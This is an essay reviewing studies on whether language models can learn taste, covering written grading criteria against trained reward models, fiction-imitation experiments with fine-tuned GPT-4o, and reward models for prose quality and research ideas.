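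Developers most often use programs to grade a model's work in mathematics and coding. But programs that checked for correct formulas and machine-checkable proofs had an AUC of at most 0.55 for predicting which mathematics answer the asker accepted. Criteria about the argument, such as whether every inference is justified, did better. In coding, the programs scored only 0.55 at predicting which changes maintainers would merge. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from an organisation that tests AI systems, raises the related concern that if AI systems do best on tasks a program can score, such scores will make them look more useful than they are in ordinary work.

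In a typical humour task, the criteria captured 85% of the predictable signal and the programs only 30%. The criteria's success surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. One of the strongest criteria was whether the joke sets up a false expectation and then reveals the truth. A language model trained on many thousands of jokes can apparently detect this, though no simple program can. So applying a criterion may take a lot of unstated knowledge, even when the criterion is easy to write down.

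Across the tasks, the criteria work best for experts' selections and worst for crowds' votes. Among academic papers, the criteria capture 64% of the signal for papers that a conference singles out, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. These differences are small, and the citation figure rests on only 478 papers. In fiction, the contrast looks much greater. The criteria show no gap on a guest editor's list of the best very short stories, against 43% for crowd votes. But neither the criteria (0.605) nor the full model (0.593) predicted the editor's choices well, so there may be no gap simply because the full model learned little of the editor's taste.

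The gap also grows with the number of people who take part in a judgement (the rank correlation is 0.46 over 28 tasks, where 1 would mean the two orderings match exactly). Spangher and colleagues connect this to Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to a group and not to its members. The connection is weak because, as they acknowledge in an appendix, the number of judges mostly reflects the type of judge. One person accepts an answer, about four reviewers assess a paper, and a crowd votes. Crowds also differ from editors in ways unrelated to collective knowledge, particularly because they can often see how others have voted.

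Other differences between tasks seem at least as informative. On average, the criteria missed 30% of the signal for whole compositions, such as a paper or a story, and 13% for answers to a stated problem. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new tasks. But it makes sense, because readers can infer much of what a good answer should do from the question. Technical vocabulary didn't predict how much the criteria missed.

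For citations, part of what the criteria miss lies outside the paper. The researchers gave the criteria-based predictor a crude record of the field, based on how well the most similar papers in the training data had been cited. Without any new criteria, its AUC rose from 0.627 to 0.746, closing nearly half the gap to the full model. One possible reason is that how original a paper looks depends on what else its readers have read, but the record may also just have captured which topics were fashionable. The same addition did not improve predictions for jokes.

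Sometimes the gap between the written criteria and the full model comes from disagreement between groups. One task was to predict which posts moderators had removed from four Reddit forums about books, horror stories and *Game of Thrones*. With a single set of weights for all four forums, the criteria had an AUC of 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model. When the researchers fitted the weights separately for each forum, the criteria reached 0.837 on the forum about books and between about 0.70 and 0.76 on the others. The moderators' standards could largely be put into words, but each forum weighed them differently. Reward models have the same problem when developers pool ratings and ignore who the raters were. Disagreement between groups doesn't explain the gap everywhere, because separate weights for different subfields gave no improvement on eight other tasks, including story upvotes.

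### Choosing the best by written criteria

Developers often use a scoring model to pick the best of several candidates, so it matters how often the written criteria would pick the wrong one. Spangher and colleagues tested this on sixteen tasks in which people had chosen among several real texts. On thirteen of them, the full model picked the text people had chosen more often than the criteria did.

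The difference was largest for citations, where the full model was right 17 percentage points more often. When the two picks differed, the full model's pick was the real winner 4.4 times as often as the criteria's. The ratio was 2.1 for papers accepted by a conference and 1.5 for story upvotes. For accepted answers in mathematics, the full model was right nearly 7 percentage points more often, even though the gap in AUC was tiny. When candidates are close, a slight difference in judgement can change which comes first.

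These comparisons treat a highly cited paper or a popular story as the right choice, but someone who wants sound papers or lasting stories might choose differently.

The researchers then compared the predictors on text by language models. For each prompt, they generated 18 replies by giving three language models six sets of instructions, such as to write like a human, casually or with literary ambition. They mixed these with real human replies. On average, the reply that the full model ranked highest was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, and the reply that the criteria ranked highest was at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. The researchers' explanation is that the full model processes the whole text, so it can detect most of what the criteria describe, and its top-ranked reply tends to meet them too, while the criteria can't account for qualities that aren't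 on the list.

Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria gave higher scores for escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave higher scores for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For example, among the stories written for a prompt about a necromancer, the one that scored highest on the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice. Half of it was dialogue, and it got full marks for escalation and payoff but none for voice. The full model gave a higher score to a first-person account with no dialogue, which got full marks for voice but none for escalation or payoff.

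This does not prove that training a model on written criteria will remove good taste from its stories. No person judged the generated texts, so those the full model rated highest may not have been better. The researchers also left training a model against either predictor for later work. People have words for rhythm, subtext and voice, and the criteria for stories included rhythm. The difference may therefore come less from which qualities the criteria mention than from how much weight each one gets, or how well the judge can recognise it.

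### Whether the gap is tacit knowledge

Spangher and colleagues claim only to have measured a gap that remains after they tested a number of other explanations, not tacit knowledge itself.

Some of those tests are convincing. The full model hadn't just memorised particular judges' preferences. On the mathematics site, where users can offer a reward for a good answer, the gap was about the same for users whose choices the model was trained on (0.029) as for other users (0.032). The gap was also no larger for texts that the underlying language model could have read in its original training than for texts written later. Better ways of combining the marks didn't help, so the criteria's weaker predictions weren't just due to a clumsy formula.

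To find out what the criteria missed, two people read 50 texts for each task that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did, and described what the texts had in common. They mentioned clear writing in about a third of the texts, a twist or surprise in about a quarter, and often novelty too. The readers could therefore name, in ordinary words, much of what the criteria seemed to have missed, but none of the attempts to name the missing qualities narrowed the gap by more than 0.025.

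One explanation is that a language model may know that a story should be novel without being able to tell whether it is, like Ryle's bad chess player, who knows the maxims but can't apply them. If so, the gap partly reflects how well the judge applies criteria. On jokes, the same criteria had an AUC of 0.752 with the usual judge and 0.679 with a judge a quarter of its size. Rewriting the judge's instructions also made a difference. For paper acceptance, instructions rewritten to suit the usual judge raised the AUC of the 24 strongest criteria from 0.642 to 0.694, mainly because the judge had been marking too many criteria as not applicable.

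The researchers reply that better judges would add little. Combining the marks of seven language models raised the score by at most 0.005 on the two tasks they tried, and even with the best instructions, the score for predicting paper acceptance was about 0.08 below the full model's. This addresses the concern about this particular judge, but seven models with similar blind spots could all miss the same subtext. Bavaresco (2025) compared language models with human judges on more than 70,000 items and found good agreement on some tasks, such as judging whether a reply follows its instructions, but inconsistent agreement overall. In the original study, no human expert applied the criteria, so nobody knows how much of the gap an experienced reader with the same list would close.

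Other limitations could make the measured gap too small. The full model has only 8 billion parameters, and its score on stories was still rising when the researchers ran out of training data, at about 77,000 stories. A model that learned more from the votes would probably outperform the criteria by a wider margin.

The full model also misses some of what the judges share. For paper acceptance, the average recommendation of half of a paper's reviewers predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model. This comparison favours the reviewers a little, because their recommendations help to determine the decision. But if 0.881 is closer to the limit of what can be predicted, the criteria capture about 44% of the predictable part instead of 61%. All the percentages in the study are shares of what one fairly small model could learn.

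The study dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. The most useful check would be to have experts write the criteria, which nobody in any of the seven fields did for the study. The instruction sheet for sexing chicks suggests how much such criteria might capture. If criteria written by experienced readers of r/WritingPrompts came close to 0.79, most of the gap would consist of things people can put into words.

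## Teaching a model to write from books, edits and readers' choices

A model that predicts which stories people will like can, to some extent, recognise good work. Writing in a particular author's voice is a separate ability, and so is finding a new voice that others might want to imitate. People often have one of these abilities without the others. Many good editors can't write fiction, and a brilliant parodist may have no style of her own. The most thorough experiment on language models concerns imitation.

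### Imitating fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each author, the writers got 20 excerpts, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. They could take as long as they liked, and earned $75 for up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three leading models of 2024, got the same instructions.

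The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained each copy to write the original passage from its description. They left out the passages that the writing tasks were based on.

Readers then compared a human excerpt with a model's, without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they picked the better written excerpt. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and picked the excerpt closer to it. The study used 150 pairs with prompted models and 90 with fine-tuned ones. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

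The results are in odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The odds ratio here is the odds that a reader picks the model's excerpt divided by the odds that she picks the human one. Since she has to pick one of them, the human odds are just the model's odds turned upside down, and the ratio is the square of the model's odds. So

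model's win rate = √(odds ratio) / (1 + √(odds ratio))

An odds ratio of 1.87 means odds of about 1.37 and a win rate of 58%. (Anyone who takes 1.87 for the odds themselves will get 65%, which is too high.)

| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompting only | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Style, prompting only | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Quality, after fine-tuning | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
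| Style, after fine-tuning | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Trained readers chose the model's excerpt only about a quarter of the time when the model was prompted without fine-tuning. After the model was fine-tuned, they chose its excerpt more than half the time, and by a wide margin on style. The margin on quality is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 52% to 63%. General readers liked the prompted models' prose and liked the fine-tuned prose even more.

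Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report larger figures in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* for what appear to be the same trained readers. These readers preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before the model was fine-tuned, and the model's writing in 62% afterwards. The figures are probably based on the majority verdict for each pair, because 124 of 150 pairs is 82.7% and 56 of 90 is 62%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also studied readers' written reasons for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while trained readers wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

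The two groups also differed in how far they agreed among themselves. The researchers measured this with a version of kappa, as in the study of wine judges:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two answers are equally common, two readers will agree half the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.67 means that they agree about five times in six. Trained readers had kappas between 0.41 and 0.67, and the highest was for the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts. They mostly agreed on which pairs the model had won and which it had lost, so their 58% doesn't mean that every pair was nearly a toss-up. General readers had kappas between 0.08 and 0.26, which is not far from chance. They tended to choose the model's prose, but agreed much less about which of its excerpts were good.

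This is better evidence of shared taste than the conference reviewers provided, though the trained readers came from a few American programmes and may share the taste of one school of writing.

A weakness of the study is that all 4,320 judgements of fine-tuned prose concern just 30 model-written excerpts, one for each author. Chakrabarty and colleagues allowed for the fact that each reader gave many verdicts, but many verdicts on one excerpt aren't independent either. The true uncertainty about what the model would write next is therefore probably larger than the published intervals suggest. On the other hand, a few lucky excerpts can't explain the result. The model won more than half of its comparisons on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and on style for 29. (These counts pool the two groups, and general readers outnumbered trained ones by seven to one.)

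### What the books added

The prompted models were given 20 examples as well as instructions. Fine-tuning supplied far more examples and changed the model itself instead of only its input, so it is only roughly right to say that examples taught the model what instructions could not.

Some of the gain came from removing features typical of AI-written text. Pangram, a program that detects such text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, those that Pangram scored as more obviously artificial did worse with trained readers. Clichés accounted for 16.4% of this effect, and clichés together with two other measured features of style accounted for about a quarter. After fine-tuning, the share due to clichés fell to 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Removing clichés therefore helped, but they were a fairly small part of what trained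 readers disliked.

Across the 30 authors, the size of the training set had almost no correlation with how much fine-tuning helped. Every set contained an author's complete works, so this doesn't show that a few pages would be enough. *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (University of Michigan, 2026), an interview about the study, attributes one author's resistance to imitation partly to his having written fewer books, which fits poorly with the lack of correlation. The interview's other explanation seems more promising: his transgressive humour, internet slang and sudden changes of tone are hard to reproduce without making them bland.

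Another possible reason size didn't matter is that GPT-4o's original training data probably included many of these books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other models to expand plot summaries into full text, then gave them summaries of passages from books outside the fine-tuning set. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of these books, counting every run of at least five matching words over 100 attempts at each passage. Most of the matching runs were shorter than ten words, but the longest exceeded 460. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text from more than 30 unrelated authors. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had about the same effect, but after training on machine-written stories, the models reproduced very little. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning restores a model's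 access to books it had already stored.

If so, the fine-tuned models in the earlier study may have recovered much of each author's voice instead of learning it from the new training. Their excerpts overlapped little with the original passages, scoring at most 0.23 on a scale where 1 is a complete match, so the models weren't simply reciting. But a model can retain a voice without retaining whole sentences, and a little fine-tuning might be enough to bring it out. This would still count as learning from demonstration, since the books were the demonstrations whenever the model read them, but the result would be less encouraging for an unknown novelist with one unpublished manuscript. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune a model on a writer whose books all appeared after the model's original training and see whether trained readers still preferred its imitations.

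### What blind comparisons measure

Both the models and the hired writers were imitating famous authors such as Rushdie and Atwood, although the writers' training had presumably encouraged them to sound like themselves. No reader compared the quality of a model's excerpt with the author's own passage. So the 58% means that a fine-tuned model could imitate a famous author slightly better than a good young writer could, but it is little evidence of whether the model writes as well as the famous author.

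The instructions also left fewer choices to make, because they specified the content of each passage in detail and the author had already decided what should happen and what to leave out. A 450-word passage doesn't require a writer to keep a character consistent or make an ending resolve something from chapter two. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that people can assemble a longer work from short pieces, and that it still has to sustain its voice from passage to passage. Their reply seems right about the prose but much less so about the plot.

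In March 2026 the New York Times ran a larger but looser test. It asked an AI to choose a piece of strong writing and then write its own version. More than 86,000 readers compared short passages, and 54% preferred the AI's, close to the 57% preference for prompted models among general readers in the earlier study. The blogger mleddy preferred the human passage three times out of five, and complains in *AI or Humans?* (2026) that some of the human passages weren't especially good. FlowingData (2026) says longer passages would probably favour human writers for now.

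Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, raises a more basic objection. People want to prefer human writing, and they favour whichever text is labelled human. In a blind test, they may therefore guess which text a person wrote and then prefer that one. But in a 2024 study of poems that Read cites, people correctly told AI poems from human ones only 46.6% of the time, apparently because they mistook the simpler AI poems for human work. If Read is right, a preference test partly measures people's beliefs about what AI writing looks like.

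This could partly explain the trained readers' choices. They may have spotted the prompted models by their clichés and marked them down, and fine-tuning removed those clues. But losing the clues should only have brought the model up to 50%. To reach 58% on quality and 74% on style, its prose had to seem either better or more human than the hired writers' imitations. Researchers could separate these two explanations by asking some readers which excerpt is better and others which one a person wrote.

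*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) found a different result with longer texts. It compared professional translations of 15 recent novels with translations by a system built on a language model, using openings of up to about 8,000 words. Readers couldn't reliably tell which was which, but when they read closely, they preferred the human translation by a statistically significant margin. They also often preferred whichever version they believed to be human, as Read would expect. Automatic measures of translation quality scored the machine translations higher. The study had only two readers for each book, and a translator doesn't have to invent a plot or a voice, so it is only modest evidence against extrapolating from results at 450 words.

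### Learning from editors' corrections

An edited draft shows what the editor rejected, which a finished book does not. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), professional writers edited paragraphs written by three language models. They agreed on many of the faults, which the researchers sorted into seven kinds, including clichés and unnecessary exposition.

A follow-up, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), used 1,000 of these edited paragraphs to train reward models. Each paragraph supplied a quality score for the draft and for the edited version, and a comparison that ranked the edited version higher. The paper compared the best reward model with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, GPT-4o and the Pangram detector on five collections of pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

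| Pairs to judge (% correct) | Trained on edits | o3 | GPT-4o | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text against a model's | 99.8 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Longer texts, human and AI | 80.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| Model drafts and edited versions | 72.6 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
| Award-winning authors against trained writers | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Crowd votes on chatbot answers | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
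| Average | 74.3 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

The average overstates how well the edit-trained model judges writing, because a program that only detects AI text gets a perfect score on the top row. Without that row, the model averages 67.9% and o3 63.5%. The model had learned more than detection, since it did reasonably well on pairs in which people wrote both texts, where the detector was useless. But o3 did just as well on those pairs with no special training. The edit-trained model's clearest gain was on edited drafts, the kind of text it was trained on. On crowd votes it was no better than guessing, so what it learned from professional editors didn't help it predict the public's preferences.

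GPT-4o's 7.5% means it chose the AI text over the human one more than nine times in ten. Putting five examples in its prompt raised its average from 40.9% to 54.3%, but adding more didn't help. As with the fifty authors, a few examples in a prompt helped much less than training did.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested whether the reward model could help improve prose. They trained language models to find weak phrases in a draft and rewrite them. For each of 100 drafts, they generated 20 edited versions and had the reward model choose the best. Nine professional writers ranked this choice against the original draft and a random edit. The reward model's choice had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Editing alone therefore helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from choosing among the edits.

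The reward model's scores matched the writers' preferences in 66% of comparisons overall. When the scores for two versions differed by half a point or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, but this rose to 80% when they differed by more than three points. An editor could reasonably use such a model to discard the worst drafts, but should not use it to choose between drafts with similar scores.

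### Predicting readers' choices in fiction

Edits are expensive to collect, whereas readers' votes already exist in large numbers. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built the *LitBench* test from pairs of stories on r/WritingPrompts, the forum that also supplied the story upvotes in the study of written criteria. They tried to remove influences other than quality. The winning story in each pair had to have clearly more votes despite being posted later, so it couldn't have won by being there longer. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones.

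Reward models trained on 43,827 such pairs picked the winner 78% of the time on 2,480 newer pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge not trained on the pairs, reached 73%, and most small open models scored between 56% and 60%. Careful selection of the pairs mattered more than their number. A small model trained on about 395,000 pairs that were not controlled for posting time reached only 65%. When trained on over a million pairs controlled for posting time but not length, it reached 70% and had mostly learned to prefer the longer story.

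*Beyond Correctness* (2025), by ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, seems at first to contradict these results. Its test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, all written by language models. After a filter removed texts with factual or grammatical errors, eleven trained annotators scored the rest for creativity, style and emotional effect. On average, four standard reward models picked the text the annotators preferred 52.7% of the time, and 14 language models acting as judges did so 53.9% of the time, both little better than guessing.

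However, nobody had trained these reward models on fiction, and one of them was built to grade mathematics. Their failure shows that a general reward model doesn't acquire literary taste as a by-product, but a model can learn some of it from suitable choices, as LitBench's models did. Some of the figures also look doubtful. Two of the four reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error. The most extreme scores, such as 18% for one model and 82% for another on Chinese poems, may rest on only eleven pairs, because nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh.

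The paper's headline figure of 81.8% is the English score of one reward model that reasons in writing before it chooses. The same model gets 73.3% in Chinese, and the three models of this type average about 65% across the two languages. On LitBench, reasoning before the verdict lowered a trained model's accuracy to 72%. Putting reasons into words may lead a model to weigh the wrong things, as it did with the students who analysed their jam, but the two tests used different models and texts, so comparing them can't settle the question.

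People might give more informative reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains reward models on human critiques as well as choices, and uses LitBench as one of seven tests. If critiques improved results on fiction, that would suggest readers can put into words some of what their votes don't show.

The strongest of these results so far are 78% on LitBench and 81.8% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench. They aren't comparable, because LitBench uses popularity among Reddit users, while WritingPreferenceBench uses the scores of four annotators who had practised on the same rubric. Neither result shows that a model would recognise a story that most readers dislike on first reading and admire later.

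### Finding a new voice

None of these experiments tested whether a model could write in a voice of its own, but the work on edits gives an indirect hint. Chakrabarty and colleagues had language models write passages from instructions of about 30 words, then from instructions of 150 to 200 words that gave more detail about the content. A retrained version of their reward model scored the results out of 10. With short instructions, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6, while the award-winning authors' original passages had a median of 8.9. With detailed instructions, the newest models reached about 7.0, but trained writers working from the same details got 8.6.

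Deciding what to write therefore seems to be a large part of the models' difficulty. The gap in scores between people and machines is partly a product of the reward model's training, because the researchers had retrained it on passages by award-winning authors that they labelled 10 and passages by trained writers that they labelled 7.5. Those labels less easily explain why the models improved with more detail.

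Other studies find that the texts models write by default resemble one another. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reviews several of them. One compared 5,760 poems by GPT models with 3,874 by people and found that the models repeatedly used rhyme, four-line stanzas and the word "we". Another found that a model's stories repeat one another's plot elements, while human plots rarely recur. Much of this work used older models. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing tool developed with writers, says that newer ones appear to be improving.

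The most direct attempt to develop a new voice is *Creating a digital poet* (2026). Over seven months, experts ran a poetry workshop for GPT-4, commenting on its poems and keeping the comments in its input rather than retraining it. The model developed a distinctive style and a coherent body of work, and produced a pen name and an author portrait. This is some evidence that correction can lead a model away from its default style without an existing author to copy. But the experts decided what to encourage, so some of the voice is presumably theirs. Running several workshops with the same model and different experts could show how much. The voice would be mainly the model's if it came out similar in every workshop, and mainly the experts' if it matched their taste each time.

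A reward model could replace the experts and choose among thousands of attempts. But it would learn from earlier readers' choices, so it would have the least evidence for judging a really new voice.

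## Teaching a model to judge and propose research

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and to propose such questions. Scientists use it when they choose a thesis topic or decide which experiment to run first. It is easier to study than taste in fiction in one respect, because an experiment can test a researcher's prediction that a method will work. But no experiment can show whether the question was worth the effort, and the closest thing to a measure of that is how many later papers cite the work.

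### Learning from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on this record. Their method, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback, works like RLHF but uses recorded judgements as preference signals instead of raters' choices.

The researchers started with 2.1 million papers from 2024 or earlier in a public archive and paired papers from the same subfield and roughly the same date. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

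The judge reads the two papers' titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. For each pair, the training program collects eight attempts and compares each one's score with the average of the eight. If six are right, each right answer gets a weight of about +0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7, so the program mainly makes the rare mistakes less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the pair doesn't change the judge.

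In the tests, the judge saw each pair twice, with the papers in both orders, and had to choose correctly both times. These are the results for the best judge, which has 30 billion parameters:

| Test (% correct) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Conference review scores | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 78.1 | 86.3 |
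| Citations in biology, a field not used in training | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Citations up to 2024, after training on computer science alone | 69.7 | 76.4 |

Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, and a model that always chose the first paper would score zero. One model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, so much of its gain must have come from learning to give the same answer in both orders. Part of the larger judge's 13-point gain may have the same cause.

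OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no such training, scored 81.6% on the first test. Its one-point difference from the trained judge could easily be due to chance, since the test had 1,000 pairs. GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%), while the trained judge was ahead in mathematics and physics. So a strong general model can already predict citations about as well as the trained judge, and the training brought an open model from 12 points behind GPT-5.4 to about the same level.

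Training raised the judge's accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers published after its base model was released, so it wasn't just remembering which papers had done well. Some of what it learned also carried over between fields. Training on computer science alone raised its score in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%, though training on every field raised it to 81.2%. The gap could mean that physicists have standards of their own, or only that the computer science set was about a tenth the size of the full set.

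These pairs were easier than most of the choices a researcher faces. On the main test, the more-cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. For the review scores, Tong and colleagues removed papers whose reviewers disagreed most or were least confident, then paired papers from the top tenth with papers from the bottom tenth. The median gap was about six points on a ten-point scale. Reviewers often disagree about the papers in between, and the 88.5% is only weak evidence of how the judge would do on those.

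### What citations measure

Papers from a famous laboratory attract citations regardless of merit, and an abstract may reveal where the work was done. To test whether the judge relied on a laboratory's reputation, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and the same three months. They built another 245 pairs from papers on closely similar topics, as measured by embeddings. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points across both tests and two sizes of judge.

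This rules out the simplest version of the worry, that the judge had only learned to spot famous names and popular subjects. But two papers by the same professor may still have different co-authors, and one may come with software that thousands of people use. Tong and colleagues accept that their controls can't remove every bias in citations.

Even a perfect forecast of citations would predict how much a paper will be used, not how good it is. In one example, the judge correctly picked a new training algorithm over a method for generating practice data, on the grounds that algorithms last while data methods change quickly. That is a sensible guess about what other people will need, but it doesn't require any view on whether either paper was good. Citations also attract more citations, much as downloads attracted downloads in the Music Lab, and a community can cite a weak paper heavily because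 its members happen to be working on the same topic.

The judge's success at predicting online attention fits this reading. The attention score counts mentions in places such as news reports and social media, and does not measure scientific quality. A judge trained on citations predicted attention scores almost as well as review scores. Perhaps good papers get more citations, higher review scores and more attention, but the judge may also have learned what makes a paper attractive at first sight.

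The citation labels also cover too short a period. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it can be expected to receive, with no time limit. But their labels for the 2025 papers come from counts made in July 2026, when the oldest of those papers had been out for about eighteen months. A paper that everyone ignores for ten years and then builds on would be labeled low-impact. Good taste arguably matters most for such papers, because anyone can see the merit of a popular one. Picking out neglected papers before their reputations rose would be much better evidence of a judge's taste than predicting the first year's citations.

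### Rewarding a model for its ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a judge to train a generator, which reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. The generator wrote eight ideas for each of 4,000 papers. The judge compared each idea with the other seven, and the idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. This was a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, that had scored 77.3% on the main citation test.

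Three other language models then compared the trained generator's ideas with those of the same model before training, using 200 papers kept out of the training set. A majority chose the trained generator's idea 81.5% of the time.

Most of this improvement came from using a language model as the judge, and a smaller part probably came from training that judge on citations. Tong and colleagues also trained a copy of the generator with an untrained judge, the same small language model before it had seen any citation data. That copy won 73.0% of the time. Since 50% would mean no improvement, the untrained judge accounts for 23 points of the gain, and training the judge on citations accounts for only 8.5. On 200 papers published later in the year, the generator trained with the citation-trained judge won 83.0% of the time and the copy won 70.5%, a difference of 12.5 points. The standard error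 of such a difference is about 4 points, so the citations probably did help.

The voting is also open to doubt because a generator that has learned to write abstracts that one language model rates highly will probably get high ratings from others too. The prompt asked the three voters to predict which paper would have more citations, not to judge which idea was better. Tong and colleagues defend the procedure by noting that it picks the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But real abstracts report completed work, so that result may not carry over to generated abstracts, which can describe findings nobody has obtained.

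Other evidence suggests that language models are poor judges of proposals. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, cites a study by Baig and colleagues at Anthropic in which AI judges matched experts' preferences among AI safety proposals little better than chance. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* also compares the trained generator with the three voting models, which judged these comparisons too. The generator won 54.2% of them on average but only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro.

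No one carried out any of the ideas. Tong and colleagues say so, and suggest testing some of them as future work.

### What happened when people tried the ideas

An earlier experiment in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) shows why that matters. It used ideas for research on language models, some written by experts and some by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts who didn't know where the proposals came from had already scored them and preferred the AI's. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who each spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing whose ideas they were.

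| Mean score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell far more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, and the difference is statistically significant. The AI ideas also finished below the human ones, but with 19 human and 24 AI ideas that gap could be chance, so we can safely conclude only that the AI's lead disappeared.

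The reviewers' comments help explain why. People reading a proposal tended to assume the method would work and asked whether it would be exciting if it did. Once there were results, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. They also noticed missing comparisons that hardly anyone had mentioned before. Some AI proposals had gained credit for ambitious plans, such as recruiting native speakers of many languages to rate the outputs. The researchers replaced these human ratings with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving out the six affected ideas didn't change the result.

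The scores ideas received as proposals were mostly only weakly correlated with their scores after the work was done. For the AI's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. Reviewers are inconsistent, and 43 projects is a small sample, so some of this weakness must be noise. Still, this is a problem for training a model on expert taste, because a reward model that predicted the proposal scores perfectly would have predicted the later scores poorly. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* rewarded its generator entirely for how its proposals looked.

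The execution study covered only ideas about prompting language models, which a person can test in three months. Its result may not hold for larger projects or newer models.

### Learning from results

Developers could avoid this problem by training models on experimental results instead of people's opinions of the proposals. Silver and Sutton recommend this, and it also meets Kahneman and Klein's requirement that a judge get feedback.

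General skill with language doesn't seem to be enough to judge research ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict, from descriptions of two competing ideas, which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Strong models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool for looking up papers. But models can learn the task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models fine-tuned on published benchmark results matched or outperformed leading models. Its data cover only language processing, and it doesn't test whether the forecasts help anyone choose better projects.

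*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) comes closer to that test. It uses more than 2,600 records of experiments in nine areas of AI development, such as changes to the way a model is trained. Giving a language model knowledge drawn from earlier experiments in the same area raised the rank correlation between its ordering of new experiments and the true order by 0.27. When an automated system could run only a fixed number of experiments, this knowledge raised the best improvement the system found by 15.8%. Knowledge from other areas raised it by 11.6%, so some of the experience carries over. Adding such knowledge could help more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer.

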